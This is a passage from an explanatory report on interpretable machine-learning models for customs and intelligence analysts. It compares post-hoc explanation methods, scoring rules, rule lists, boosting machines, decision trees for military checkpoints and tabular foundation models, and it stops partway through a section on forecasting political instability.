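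*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare analysts some confusion, but agreement would then be weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate, because the model was trained to produce it.

### The case for imperfect explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations can produce knowledge even though they only approximate the model. Like Lipton, Oh compares them with the reasons people give for their own decisions, and cites studies in which experts' reported reasoning often differed from what they had attended to. People trust such experts because of their track record, and Oh sees no reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard.

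Two ideas support the argument. "Mediated understanding" means that knowledge comes from a cycle in which an explanation suggests a hypothesis about the world, someone tests it, and the result improves both the hypothesis and the choice of explanation method. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation can be true within stated limits, as a simplified scientific model is. For example, if SHAP points to a freight forwarder, a customs unit can open a random sample of that forwarder's crates. The unit then learns something about the forwarder, so it hardly matters whether SHAP described the 500 trees correctly.

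This works for research into how smugglers operate, but less well for an analyst who has to decide today whether one flag rests on a mistake, because her question is about the model. It also requires running the test, which is rarely possible for a forecast of a coup. Oh limits the defence to scientific models whose workings are open to inspection, which would exclude a sealed commercial product, and to explanation methods that do better than random.

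### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

In September 2026 Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer offered a more direct test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. With partial dependence plots, this means reading the height of each feature's curve for a new case and adding the readings to a constant. SHAP gives values for single cases rather than a curve, so they built a curve for each feature by sorting the training cases into 20 groups by feature value, averaging the SHAP values in each group and joining the averages. They converted LIME's output in a similar way. They fitted only the constant, so a good result had to come from the explanation.

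They applied this to four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets. SHAP's curves reproduced 80 percent of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, ALE's 71 percent, partial dependence's 70 percent and LIME's 54 percent. When the researchers shuffled the values within each SHAP curve, the rebuilt predictor did worse than always guessing the average, so the test result depends on what the explanation contains.

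They also compared the rebuilt predictors with the true outcomes. AUC applies only to the eight datasets with a yes-or-no outcome:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Weighted sum of the raw features | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
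| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves. LIME's rebuilt predictor did worse than a plain weighted sum, partly because LIME tends to underestimate effect sizes.

Which explanation method performed best depended largely on whether features were correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary that treats features one at a time. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP did very slightly worse than partial dependence, as the proof predicts. On the real datasets, where features were correlated, SHAP did better on 12 of 13. At a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence curves reproduced only 54 percent of the variation in a neural network's output, but rescaling them raised this to 81 percent. This suggests a simple check, since a large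 gain from rescaling is a sign that correlated features have distorted the curves. Analysts probably need this check for intelligence data, because a person's calls, payments and journeys tend to be correlated. The averages may also overstate how well partial dependence performs, since the researchers left out one dataset on which it had failed badly.

Agencies should also be careful about how they compare explanation tools. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether common quality measures detected the damage. Two measures that reward an explanation for concentrating on few features rated the intact version better only about a third of the time, so a buyer who used them would usually pick the worse explanation.

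Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's position, because a black box with SHAP is more accurate than the additive model and its explanation conveys nearly as much. The results can also be read less favourably, because the black boxes' extra accuracy comes from interactions between features, such as a low price that matters only on a roundabout route, and curves for single features can't show interactions. The SHAP curves therefore show an analyst only the part of the black box that a readable model could have supplied, without the interactions that justified using a black box.

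The test also didn't require anyone to understand the explanations. The researchers acknowledge that a method that spread its information over forty features would do well on their test but be useless to a practitioner. The additive model has the same weakness. On the spam email dataset it had 57 features, so an analyst could inspect each curve but could hardly work out a score in her head. The study didn't include short rule lists or points tables, so its figure of 0.900 can't show how accurate those would have been.

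## How are scoring rules, rule lists and other transparent models built?

An algorithm can search past cases for a model short enough to work through by hand, or people who know the work can write one. Both approaches discard information, so the methods differ mainly in how they select what to keep.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule adds a few whole-number points and turns the total into a risk. The customs unit might use an invented one like this:

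| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Declared price less than half the usual price | 3 |
| Goods on an export-control list | 2 |
| Buyer's company less than six months old | 2 |
| Route through two or more free-trade zones | 1 |

If s is the total, the risk is 1/(1 + exp(5 − s)). A crate whose only sign is a low price has a total of 3, so its risk is 1/(1 + e²), or 12 percent. A crate with a low price, a new buyer and a roundabout route has a total of 6, and its risk is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. Nobody has to calculate this at the dock, because the unit can print the results:

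| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

If the second crate's low price turns out to be a typing error, the analyst subtracts three points and reads 12 percent from the table. SHAP values for the black box could not give her that answer. Each point multiplies the odds of contraband by e, about 2.7, whatever the other signs are. A low price therefore can't count for more on a roundabout route unless the table has a separate row for the combination.

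*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) traces scores like this back to a 1928 score for parole violations. Panels of experts have often chosen the points. The other common method is to fit a logistic regression, which uses the same kind of formula with weights such as 0.83, and then round the weights to whole numbers. Small weights round to zero, so their factors drop out of the score. To prevent this, many people first scale all the weights so that the largest is 5, but this also spreads out the totals and pushes the predicted risks towards 0 and 100 percent.

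Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, looks for the best whole numbers directly. It minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of non-zero weights)

Here yᵢ is +1 if case i was positive and −1 otherwise, and sᵢ is the total score including the constant, which is −5 in the customs score. The first part, the logistic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a crate with a 12 percent risk is innocent, it adds 0.13 to the sum. If it holds contraband, it adds 2.13. Confident mistakes add a lot to the sum, so minimizing it favors probabilities that match how often cases are positive. The second part adds C₀ for each feature that receives points, so a feature stays only if it lowers the average loss by more than C₀.

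The search is hard. With 20 candidate features and weights from −5 to 5, there are more than 10²⁰ possible scores. RiskSLIM makes it manageable in two ways:

1. It replaces the loss, which is shaped like a bowl, with flat planes that touch the bowl from below. The planes are easy to minimise over, and since they never rise above the true loss, their minimum is a lower bound on what any score could achieve.
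2. It splits the possible weights into regions and discards any region whose lower bound is worse than the best score found so far. Where it finds a promising whole-number score, it adds another plane there to tighten the bound.

The optimality gap is the difference between the best score found and the lower bound, as a share of the best score. A gap of zero proves that no better score exists within the limits the user set. An older algorithm of this type stalled on an artificial problem with 20 features and had found only a poor score after six hours. RiskSLIM's version found a nearly optimal score in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

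Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with rounding on six public datasets, allowing five features and 20 minutes. RiskSLIM found a provably optimal score on two datasets and had optimality gaps of 3.5 to 28 percent on the others. Among 22,530 released prisoners, a rescaled and rounded regression ranked people by risk of rearrest about as well as RiskSLIM did, with an AUC of 0.692 against 0.699. But its predicted risks were off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM. An agency that checked only the AUC would have missed this error. In a dataset on telephone marketing, plain rounding removed every feature, so the score gave everyone the same risk of 11.9 percent. It still had the lowest calibration error of any method on the training data.

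Users can also add their own requirements. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted to predict seizures in intensive care from 87 possible inputs. Their first RiskSLIM score used six and had an AUC of 0.819. They then asked for no more than four inputs, no point that contradicted medical knowledge, and several other restrictions. The best score that met every condition had an AUC of 0.801, while rounding methods reached about 0.75 at best. Because RiskSLIM had proved its score optimal, the doctors could attribute the small loss to their own requirements rather than to a failed search. An agency could use the same procedure to measure how much the AUC would fall if it left out nationality, or any column that border officers can't check.

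### Rule lists

CORELS, which found the three rules for predicting rearrest in Florida, charges for rules instead of features. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* gives the quantity it minimises as

R = (share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, each extra rule has to correct more than 1 percent of all cases, or more than ten crates out of 1,000.

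The user supplies a set of possible conditions, such as "price below half the usual". With 122 of them, as in the Florida data, there are about 25 billion ways to choose and order five. CORELS can avoid trying most of these because the first rule that applies to a case decides it, so later rules cannot correct an early rule's mistake.

Suppose the best list so far has two rules and gets 20 of the 1,000 crates wrong, so R = 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. CORELS then reaches lists that begin with a rule about free-trade zones, which wrongly flags 35 crates. That rule alone adds 0.035 + 0.01 = 0.045 to R. Every list that starts with it must have an R of at least 0.045, so CORELS discards them all without evaluating them. If the rule had wrongly flagged only 25 crates, it would add 0.035, but any further rule would add at least another 0.01 and bring R above 0.04.

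Two further shortcuts mattered a great deal. When two lists contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better one. It also looks for cases that are identical in every column but had different outcomes, since every possible list must get some of those wrong. On the Florida data, CORELS found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove it was the best. Without the check for identical cases, it ran out of memory, at about 250 gigabytes, after more than two hours.

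The proof covers only the conditions someone supplied and the cases in the training data. If nobody supplies a threshold at half the usual price, CORELS can't find it. Other lists may also be nearly as good as the best one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all of them, which would let experienced customs officers reject a list that makes no sense to them and choose another.

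Rare targets cause more trouble. If one crate in 200 holds contraband, a list with no rules at all gets 0.5 percent of cases wrong, so R = 0.005. A single rule would already cost 0.01, and the "optimal" list is therefore to let everything through. The CORELS researchers met this problem in records of 325,800 people whom New York police had frisked or searched on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Only 3.3 percent had one. The researchers resampled the training data to make weapon finds more common, and CORELS produced this list:

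1. If the officer stopped the person because of a suspicious object, predict a weapon.
2. Otherwise, if the stop was on transit authority property, predict a weapon.

The rule list predicts no weapon for everyone else. An earlier group had built a scoring rule for the same task by reducing a regression with 7,705 variables to three, giving 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights and sounds of crime. This rule flagged over 30 percent of the stops at a threshold of one point, and found less than 25 percent of the weapons at any higher threshold. The various CORELS lists found at least 40 percent of the weapons while flagging well under 25 percent of the stops, a useful middle ground that the three-variable score couldn't reach.

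But after resampling, "predict a weapon" no longer means that a weapon is more likely than not. If a list flags a quarter of the stops and finds half of the weapons, about 7 percent of the people it flags are armed. An officer couldn't learn this from reading the rule, which specifies when to flag someone but not how often the flag is right.

### Additive models and boosting machines

Points and rules both cut a number such as price into a few bands. A generalised additive model, the kind that Selbæk and Hammer compared with black boxes, keeps the whole range. For a yes-or-no outcome, it adds the heights of its curves to get the logarithm of the odds:

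log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A scoring rule is the special case in which every curve is a staircase with whole-number steps.

Statisticians introduced these models in the 1980s and usually fitted smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research, builds the curves from small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the procedure. The program starts with a constant prediction. It fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, then adds the tree's output to that feature's curve. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, and repeats the whole cycle many times. Because no tree uses more than one feature, each feature's trees add up to a single curve. The program also trains on several different samples of the data and averages the resulting curves, which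 reduces the effect of chance patterns in any one sample.

The finished model is a set of lookup tables. To score a crate, the program reads one number from each table and adds them up. Those numbers are the exact explanation of the score.

The machine can also add tables for pairs of features. It needs one to reproduce the earlier model that scored crates 0.90 if they had both a low price and a roundabout route, and 0.15 otherwise, because no sum of two separate curves can do so. The constant is −1.73, which corresponds to a score of 0.15, and the table adds 3.93 when both signs are present, which raises the score to 0.90. An analyst would see from the table that neither sign matters alone, which was not clear from the SHAP values.

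Boosting machines did at least as well as XGBoost, a popular black box made of many trees, on three benchmark datasets that Liyanage and Thayasivam cite. Liyanage and Thayasivam also show how a developer can act on what the model displays. In a model that predicted income, sex was the fourth most important feature. They searched for settings that reduced the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn a high income, and sex fell to tenth place while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. The lower rank doesn't show that the model treats men and women alike, because other columns, such as marital status, can still carry some of the same information.

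The boosting machine's weakness, like that of the additive model of spam email, is its size. For the customs unit's 200 columns of shipping data, it would produce up to 200 curves, plus any pair tables, so it would be decomposable in Lipton's terms but not simulatable.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

People who have to decide within seconds need a smaller model, such as a fast-and-frugal tree. This is a series of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question ends the series with a decision, and both answers to the last question do. Such a tree is a rule list with one condition per rule, although people often build it without fitting it to data.

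The choice of exits determines which mistakes the tree makes. With three warning signs, a tree that exits to "threat" as soon as it finds one will miss few attackers but raise many false alarms. A tree that exits to "no threat" as soon as one sign is absent will raise few false alarms but miss many attackers, because it flags only cases that have all three signs. Three questions in a fixed order allow four such trees. *Tying up loose ends* (Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel, 2014) suggests that managers work out all the possible trees and choose the one whose balance of misses and false alarms they can accept, so that front-line staff need to remember only the questions.

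### The checkpoint study

Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, built a tree of this kind for NATO soldiers in Afghanistan, who had to judge whether an approaching vehicle carried a suicide bomber. The soldiers' instructions listed five steps (shout, show a weapon, fire a warning shot, fire at the grill or tyres, and destroy the vehicle) but didn't specify when to move from one to the next.

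The two researchers studied soldiers' actions in 1,060 incident reports from January 2004 to December 2009 that WikiLeaks had published. In 1,053 incidents, the people in the vehicle were not hostile, and soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. The other seven were successful suicide attacks. Soldiers seemed to rely on one sign, whether the vehicle slowed, stopped or moved aside when they signalled. They almost always escalated if it didn't, and always stopped escalating if it did.

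No algorithm could have learned a better rule from these reports. The seven attack reports described the damage and little else, and the only useful sign they recorded was that each vehicle had one occupant. Calling every vehicle harmless would have been wrong in just 0.7 percent of the incidents, so CORELS with λ = 0.01 would have returned an empty list. Keller and Katsikopoulos instead built their tree from military publications, observation of training, and interviews with German instructors and soldiers with combat experience:

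1. Does the vehicle have more than one occupant? If so, treat it as not hostile.
2. Otherwise, does it comply with signals? If not, treat it as hostile.
3. Otherwise, is there any further sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat it as hostile, and if not, as not hostile.

The first question rests on the view that insurgents would not waste several attackers on one car. All the experts considered the number of occupants by far the strongest sign. They also advised against treating every lone driver as hostile, because that would cause too many false alarms.

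The researchers then applied the tree to the 1,053 vehicles that had turned out to be harmless:

| Type of vehicle | Vehicles | Wrongly called hostile by the tree | Civilians injured or killed by soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several occupants | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| One occupant, did not comply | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| One occupant, complied, no further sign | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| One occupant, complied, further sign | 4 | 4 | 3 |
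| Total | 1,053 | 78 | 204 |

Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that the tree would have reduced civilian casualties by more than 60 percent, from 204 to 78. It would also have been quick, since the first question settled 84 percent of the cases. Senior German officers liked the tree and invited the researchers to write a best-practice report.

In one of the incidents, intelligence had warned of a car bomb in a Toyota Corolla. A white Corolla carrying two people approached too fast and ignored several orders to stop. Soldiers opened fire, wounding one of the occupants and a child. Under the tree, the presence of a second person would have been enough to clear the car.

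### Would the tree have saved lives?

The comparison of 204 with 78 is between people injured or killed and vehicles misclassified. Soldiers don't always shoot at a vehicle they consider hostile, or hit anyone when they do. Clearing a vehicle doesn't guarantee its occupants' safety either, because 35 of the 204 casualties came from incidents in which soldiers only showed a weapon or fired a warning shot.

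The casualties can be roughly recounted from the published figures. Suppose soldiers had fired to kill at all 78 vehicles, each with one occupant. Keller and colleagues found that lethal shots injured or killed someone in 72 percent of uses, so there would have been about 56 casualties. Suppose also that soldiers had stopped at warning shots for the other 975 vehicles, as Keller and Katsikopoulos recommend. The 857 incidents that ended at that stage or earlier produced about 4 casualties per 100, and at that rate the 975 vehicles would add about 40. The total would be about 96, still less than half of 204.

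This recount assumes that soldiers would have obeyed the tree. In 196 incidents they went beyond a warning shot, often because the vehicle kept coming. Obeying the tree would have meant holding fire while a car with two people in it kept driving towards them after a warning shot. Nobody has shown that soldiers would do that, and the study didn't include a field trial.

The second question is also less clear than it looks. The paper's counts imply that all 1,053 vehicles failed to comply at some point, but the breakdown lists 89 single-occupant vehicles as compliant. Presumably these drivers ignored the first signal and stopped after a later one. If a soldier asked the question immediately after the first signal, the tree could have classified all 163 single-occupant vehicles as hostile, about twice the 78 reported.

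Soldiers wrote reports only if they had at least shown a weapon. The data therefore omit the many drivers who stopped at the first signal, so the tree's error rate of 7 percent (78 of 1,053 cases) can't be used as a false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. For example, the tree would have classified a lone driver as hostile if his car matched an intelligence report, but if he stopped at once, there would be no record of him.

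The reports contain even less about how many attackers the tree would catch. All seven attackers were alone, so the first question would not have cleared any of them. We don't know whether the later questions would have stopped them, because the reports don't mention compliance or other signs. Even catching all seven would be weak evidence, since a tree that catches only 65 percent of attackers would do so about one time in twenty. The attackers also had no reason to evade a tree that didn't exist yet. Keller and Katsikopoulos acknowledge that insurgents could put a second person in the car, in which case soldiers would need a new tree.

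Keller and Katsikopoulos consider their test fair because they built the tree before they obtained the reports. But the test may not have been fully independent, because Keller and colleagues describe a very similar tree, with speed in place of compliance, and cite the same reports among their reasons for asking about occupants first. They interviewed five German instructors who had served in Kosovo but not in Afghanistan.

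The strongest evidence for the tree is that none of the seven recorded attacks came from a vehicle with several occupants, although soldiers injured or killed 183 people in incidents involving such vehicles. This evidence doesn't depend on the headline figure. A soldier can understand the argument, and an officer who disagrees can see which assumption to dispute.

The experts' frequency estimates deserve less confidence than their choice of questions. Keller and colleagues asked the instructors how often each combination of signs occurred and how often it meant an attack. Together, the answers imply that about 2 percent of all approaching vehicles carried a suicide bomber. Even among the 1,060 recorded incidents, which leave out nearly all ordinary traffic, the share was 0.7 percent. In a simulation based on the instructors' answers, soldiers using the best versions of the tree stopped about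 81 percent of attackers and harmed 1.9 percent of civilians, or roughly one civilian for each attacker stopped. If one vehicle in 10,000 carried a bomber and those rates held, soldiers would harm more than 200 civilians for each attacker they stopped.

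## Do transparent models lose accuracy on tabular data?

Before the customs unit chooses between the rule list and the 500 trees, it needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by using the rule list. On tabular data the loss is often small, but it varies a lot between datasets, and a new kind of black box has recently increased it.

### Why a simple model can keep up

A model's average squared error on new cases has three parts:

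expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the randomness that remains even when a model uses its inputs perfectly. For example, two crates with identical papers can have different contents. Bias is the gap between the true risk and the model's average prediction over many possible training samples. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training sample to another. Complex models tend to have less bias but more variance, because they also fit chance patterns in their training sample.

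Suppose 30 percent of low-priced crates on one route hold contraband. A complex model estimates that rate from the 21 past crates on that route. A simple model pools the route with three similar ones, which gives it 84 crates, but the average rate across the four routes is 25 percent.

| Data | Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 crates per route | Complex | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.2200 |
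| 21 crates per route | Simple | 0.2100 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.2147 |
| 84 crates per route | Complex | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 84 crates per route | Simple | 0.2100 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.2131 |

With little data, the simple model has a lower error than the more complex one despite its bias, but with four times as much data its error is slightly higher. Noise makes up at least 95 percent of the error in every row, so the choice of model has little effect on the total.

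*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds the analyst's behaviour to this account. Noisy outcomes make complex models do worse on new cases. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's term for the models that score about equally well, the Rashomon set, goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who took the name from a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f in a class whose training loss L satisfies

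L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

where θ is the loss one is willing to tolerate. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in the set.

They prove that a large Rashomon set must contain simple models if two conditions hold. First, every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. For example, a weighted sum with a weight of 2.9 is close to a points table that uses 3 instead. Second, the loss must be smooth, so that models close to each other have similar losses. If the Rashomon set is then wide enough to surround a complex model, it also contains the simple model nearby, and wider sets contain more of these simple models.

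A cruder version of the argument assumes that 1 percent of all models are good and that simple models are a random sample of all models. The probability that 500 simple models include at least one good one is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. The researchers admit that real simple models are not a random sample.

They also tested the idea on 38 public datasets with five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large (here, around 10⁻³⁷ percent of all decision trees of depth seven), all five algorithms performed within about 5 percentage points of one another. However, the algorithms sometimes also performed similarly when the measured ratio was small. Still, the result suggests that an agency could easily start by running several standard algorithms and, if they score about the same, focus on searching for a readable model.

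### When the argument fails

The argument is weakest when there is little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of labels that a complicated function produces without randomness. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts image recognition as a low-noise problem, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair.

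It also fails if the simple class can't approximate the complex one, as when a points table has no row for a combination that matters. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate. Rudin's claim is about additive models and optimised trees that fit on an index card. She considers plain linear models too simple for most problems, along with trees from older algorithms that split the data greedily.

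As with CORELS, rare targets are a problem here. The 38-dataset test used a tolerance of 5 percentage points. If only 5 percent of crates held contraband, a model that never flagged anything would be 95 percent accurate, so it would always be in the Rashomon set. An agency should therefore base the tolerance on missed contraband rather than overall errors.

Finally, most of the conditions are hard to check in practice, and some concern future cases that nobody has seen.

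### Models that arrive already trained

For years the strongest black boxes for tables were boosted trees such as XGBoost and CatBoost, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Tabular foundation models now beat them on many benchmarks. The best-known families, TabPFN and TabICL, are neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. To score a new crate, the unit gives the network that crate and its table of past crates with their outcomes. The network returns a probability without further training, so there is no formula fitted to the unit's crates for anyone to read.

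Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC at 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost. They then varied the amount of data and the share of borrowers who defaulted:

| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
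| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

When there were very few defaults, logistic regression overtook CatBoost, much as the bias-variance account would predict, but TabPFN-3 stayed ahead of both. Its advantage over CatBoost was largest with small samples and rare outcomes, where a simple model should be safest. A plausible reason, which Baesens and colleagues suggest but do not test, is that training on other tables reduces variance without adding much bias.

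This is some evidence against Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems because they can't. Loan defaults are noisy, and a lead of 0.014 over CatBoost is at least a small improvement. It doesn't refute the claim, because the benchmark included no additive models, optimised trees or scoring rules. The only reasonably strong interpretable model it tested was logistic regression, which Rudin had already called too simple.

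Logistic regression's one advantage was in predicting the overall default rate. Its average prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 points on average. A bank or an agency that knows about this error can correct it by recalibrating the scores.

### How large the gaps are

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, included the explainable boosting machine. These are its accuracies, in percent, on four collections of datasets:

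| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The boosting machine roughly tied with CatBoost on two collections and trailed it by 1 and 2 points on the others. It trailed TabICLv2, a foundation model, by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The researchers allowed at most 1,600 training cases, which probably helped TabICLv2. *TabTune* (2025) reports a similar lead, typically 2 to 4 points, for foundation models over boosted trees.

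Results differ widely between datasets, which these averages do not show. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared XGBoost with two simpler models on seven datasets. It used macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each category and then averages over the categories. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | XGBoost | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
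| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.601 |
| Income | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| Car ratings | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.358 |
| Forest type | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
| Hand gestures | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 |

On the credit and bank data, the better of the two simple models lost only 0.015, but it lost about 0.10 on forest types and 0.19 on gestures. The forest result fits the theory, since XGBoost's high score suggests little noise. The gesture result fits less well, because even XGBoost scored poorly. In general, the gaps were smaller for records of people and money than for physical measurements. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted quantities. TabPFN came first on 42 of 54 datasets, but its lead was narrowest on behavioural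 and social data. An agency might therefore expect to lose less accuracy on travel and payment records than on measurements of radio signals.

The unit would have to try several readable models, because nobody can say in advance which will work best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. Boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. For categories, such as contraband or no contraband, no method was reliably best, and the usual measures of a dataset's complexity didn't help predict which would do best.

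### Making the strong models readable

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) tried to show how a strong model, TabICL, reaches its predictions while keeping its accuracy. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, they replaced its last layer with a weighted average of past outcomes. If the past crates most similar to a new one usually held contraband, the new crate gets a high score. On 55 datasets, the modified model reached 82.9 percent accuracy, compared with 83.3 percent for the full TabICL.

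An analyst could check that average by hand, but the weight was spread over the equivalent of 12 to 29 percent of the training cases. With 1,000 past crates, she would have to read 120 to 290 files. When the researchers limited the average to five cases, accuracy fell to 81.3 percent. She could manage five files, and an experienced officer might see at once that one of them is a poor match. She still couldn't tell why the network rated them as similar, because it compares lists of 512 numbers that have no stated meaning.

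Eisenberg and colleagues produce a weighted sum of the original columns instead. Their method first fits one sum to the foundation model's predictions for all past cases. For each new case, it finds the 400 past cases with the most similar representations in the foundation model, fits a second sum to the remaining errors, and adds the two sums together. The method trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

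The resulting weights produce the score, so they are more than a post-hoc explanation, but every crate gets its own formula. If the analyst corrects a mistyped price, the 400 neighbours may change, and the weights with them, so she has to rerun the program, as she would with the 500 trees. The researchers acknowledge that even a column with a weight of zero may have affected the result by influencing which neighbours were chosen. The shared sum stays the same for every case, so a person could learn it once, but it is much less accurate without the correction. On ten datasets, it was right 76.1 percent of the time on its own and 89.9 percent with the correction.

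Elhadri and colleagues' model, XNNTab, starts from an ordinary neural network. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the network's activity, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those features. Another program then searches for a rule that describes the training cases in which each feature is most active, such as "unmarried, aged 22 or under, works at most 32.5 hours a week". XNNTab matched XGBoost on the gestures dataset, with an F1 of 0.634, but fell well short of it on the forests dataset, with an F1 of 0.878.

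This model's terms add up exactly to its output, but their names describe them only approximately. The rule just quoted covers only 38 percent of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and the researchers concede that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete, so faithfulness is again a problem. The number of terms per decision also varies, from about 3 for spam to 115 for forest types.

In all three methods, a person can follow only the last step. The five similar cases seem the most useful to an analyst, because she can look them up and judge them without trusting the network's explanation of its output.

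A true points table avoids these problems if people understand its columns. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, had volunteers rate how well they understood each column in two datasets. From the ten most predictive columns, they kept the five that people understood best, and they report that the models remained accurate.

### What a small gap costs

A difference of 0.02 in AUC is easier to judge when converted into numbers of crates. Suppose 10,000 crates arrive, 100 of them hold contraband, and the unit can open the 500 with the highest scores. Suppose also that the scores of crates with and without contraband follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means d standard deviations apart. Then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and the AUC determines how many crates of each kind are in the top 500.

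The first pair of AUCs below comes from Selbæk and Hammer's test of an additive model against black boxes, and the other two come from the loan data.

| Model | AUC | Contraband found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.900 | 55 | 45 | 445 |
| Black boxes | 0.917 | 60 | 40 | 440 |
| Logistic regression, 15% default | 0.716 | 20 | 80 | 480 |
| TabPFN-3, 15% default | 0.783 | 29 | 71 | 471 |
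| Logistic regression, 0.25% default | 0.689 | 17 | 83 | 483 |
| TabPFN-3, 0.25% default | 0.718 | 20 | 80 | 480 |

Opening 500 crates at random would find 5. With the same number of openings, the additive model finds 55 and the black boxes find 60, so the black boxes also produce five fewer false alarms. To find 60 with the additive model, the unit would have to open about 650 crates. Using the readable model therefore means either missing five more shipments or opening 150 more crates. For logistic regression on the first set of loans, matching TabPFN-3 would take about 870 openings.

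Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, and two models with the same AUC can have different numbers of smugglers in their top 500. If the unit has records of a few thousand crates that it opened regardless of score and kept out of training, it can rank them with each model and compare the amount of contraband in each model's top 5 percent.

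## What has the forecasting of war and political instability shown?

Political scientists have for decades run in public the kind of model comparison that the customs unit would have to run in secret. Coups and civil wars eventually become public knowledge, so anyone can check the forecasts. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the field's best-known model, which came from the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force.

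### The Task Force model

The model ranks stable countries by their risk of becoming unstable two years later. Instability here means a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, the sudden failure of a democracy or of central authority, or mass killing by a state. The researchers counted 141 such episodes from 1955 to 2003. That is about 1.9 percent of country-years (one country in one year). They tested a large number of variables and kept four:

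| Variable | Comparison | Odds of instability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
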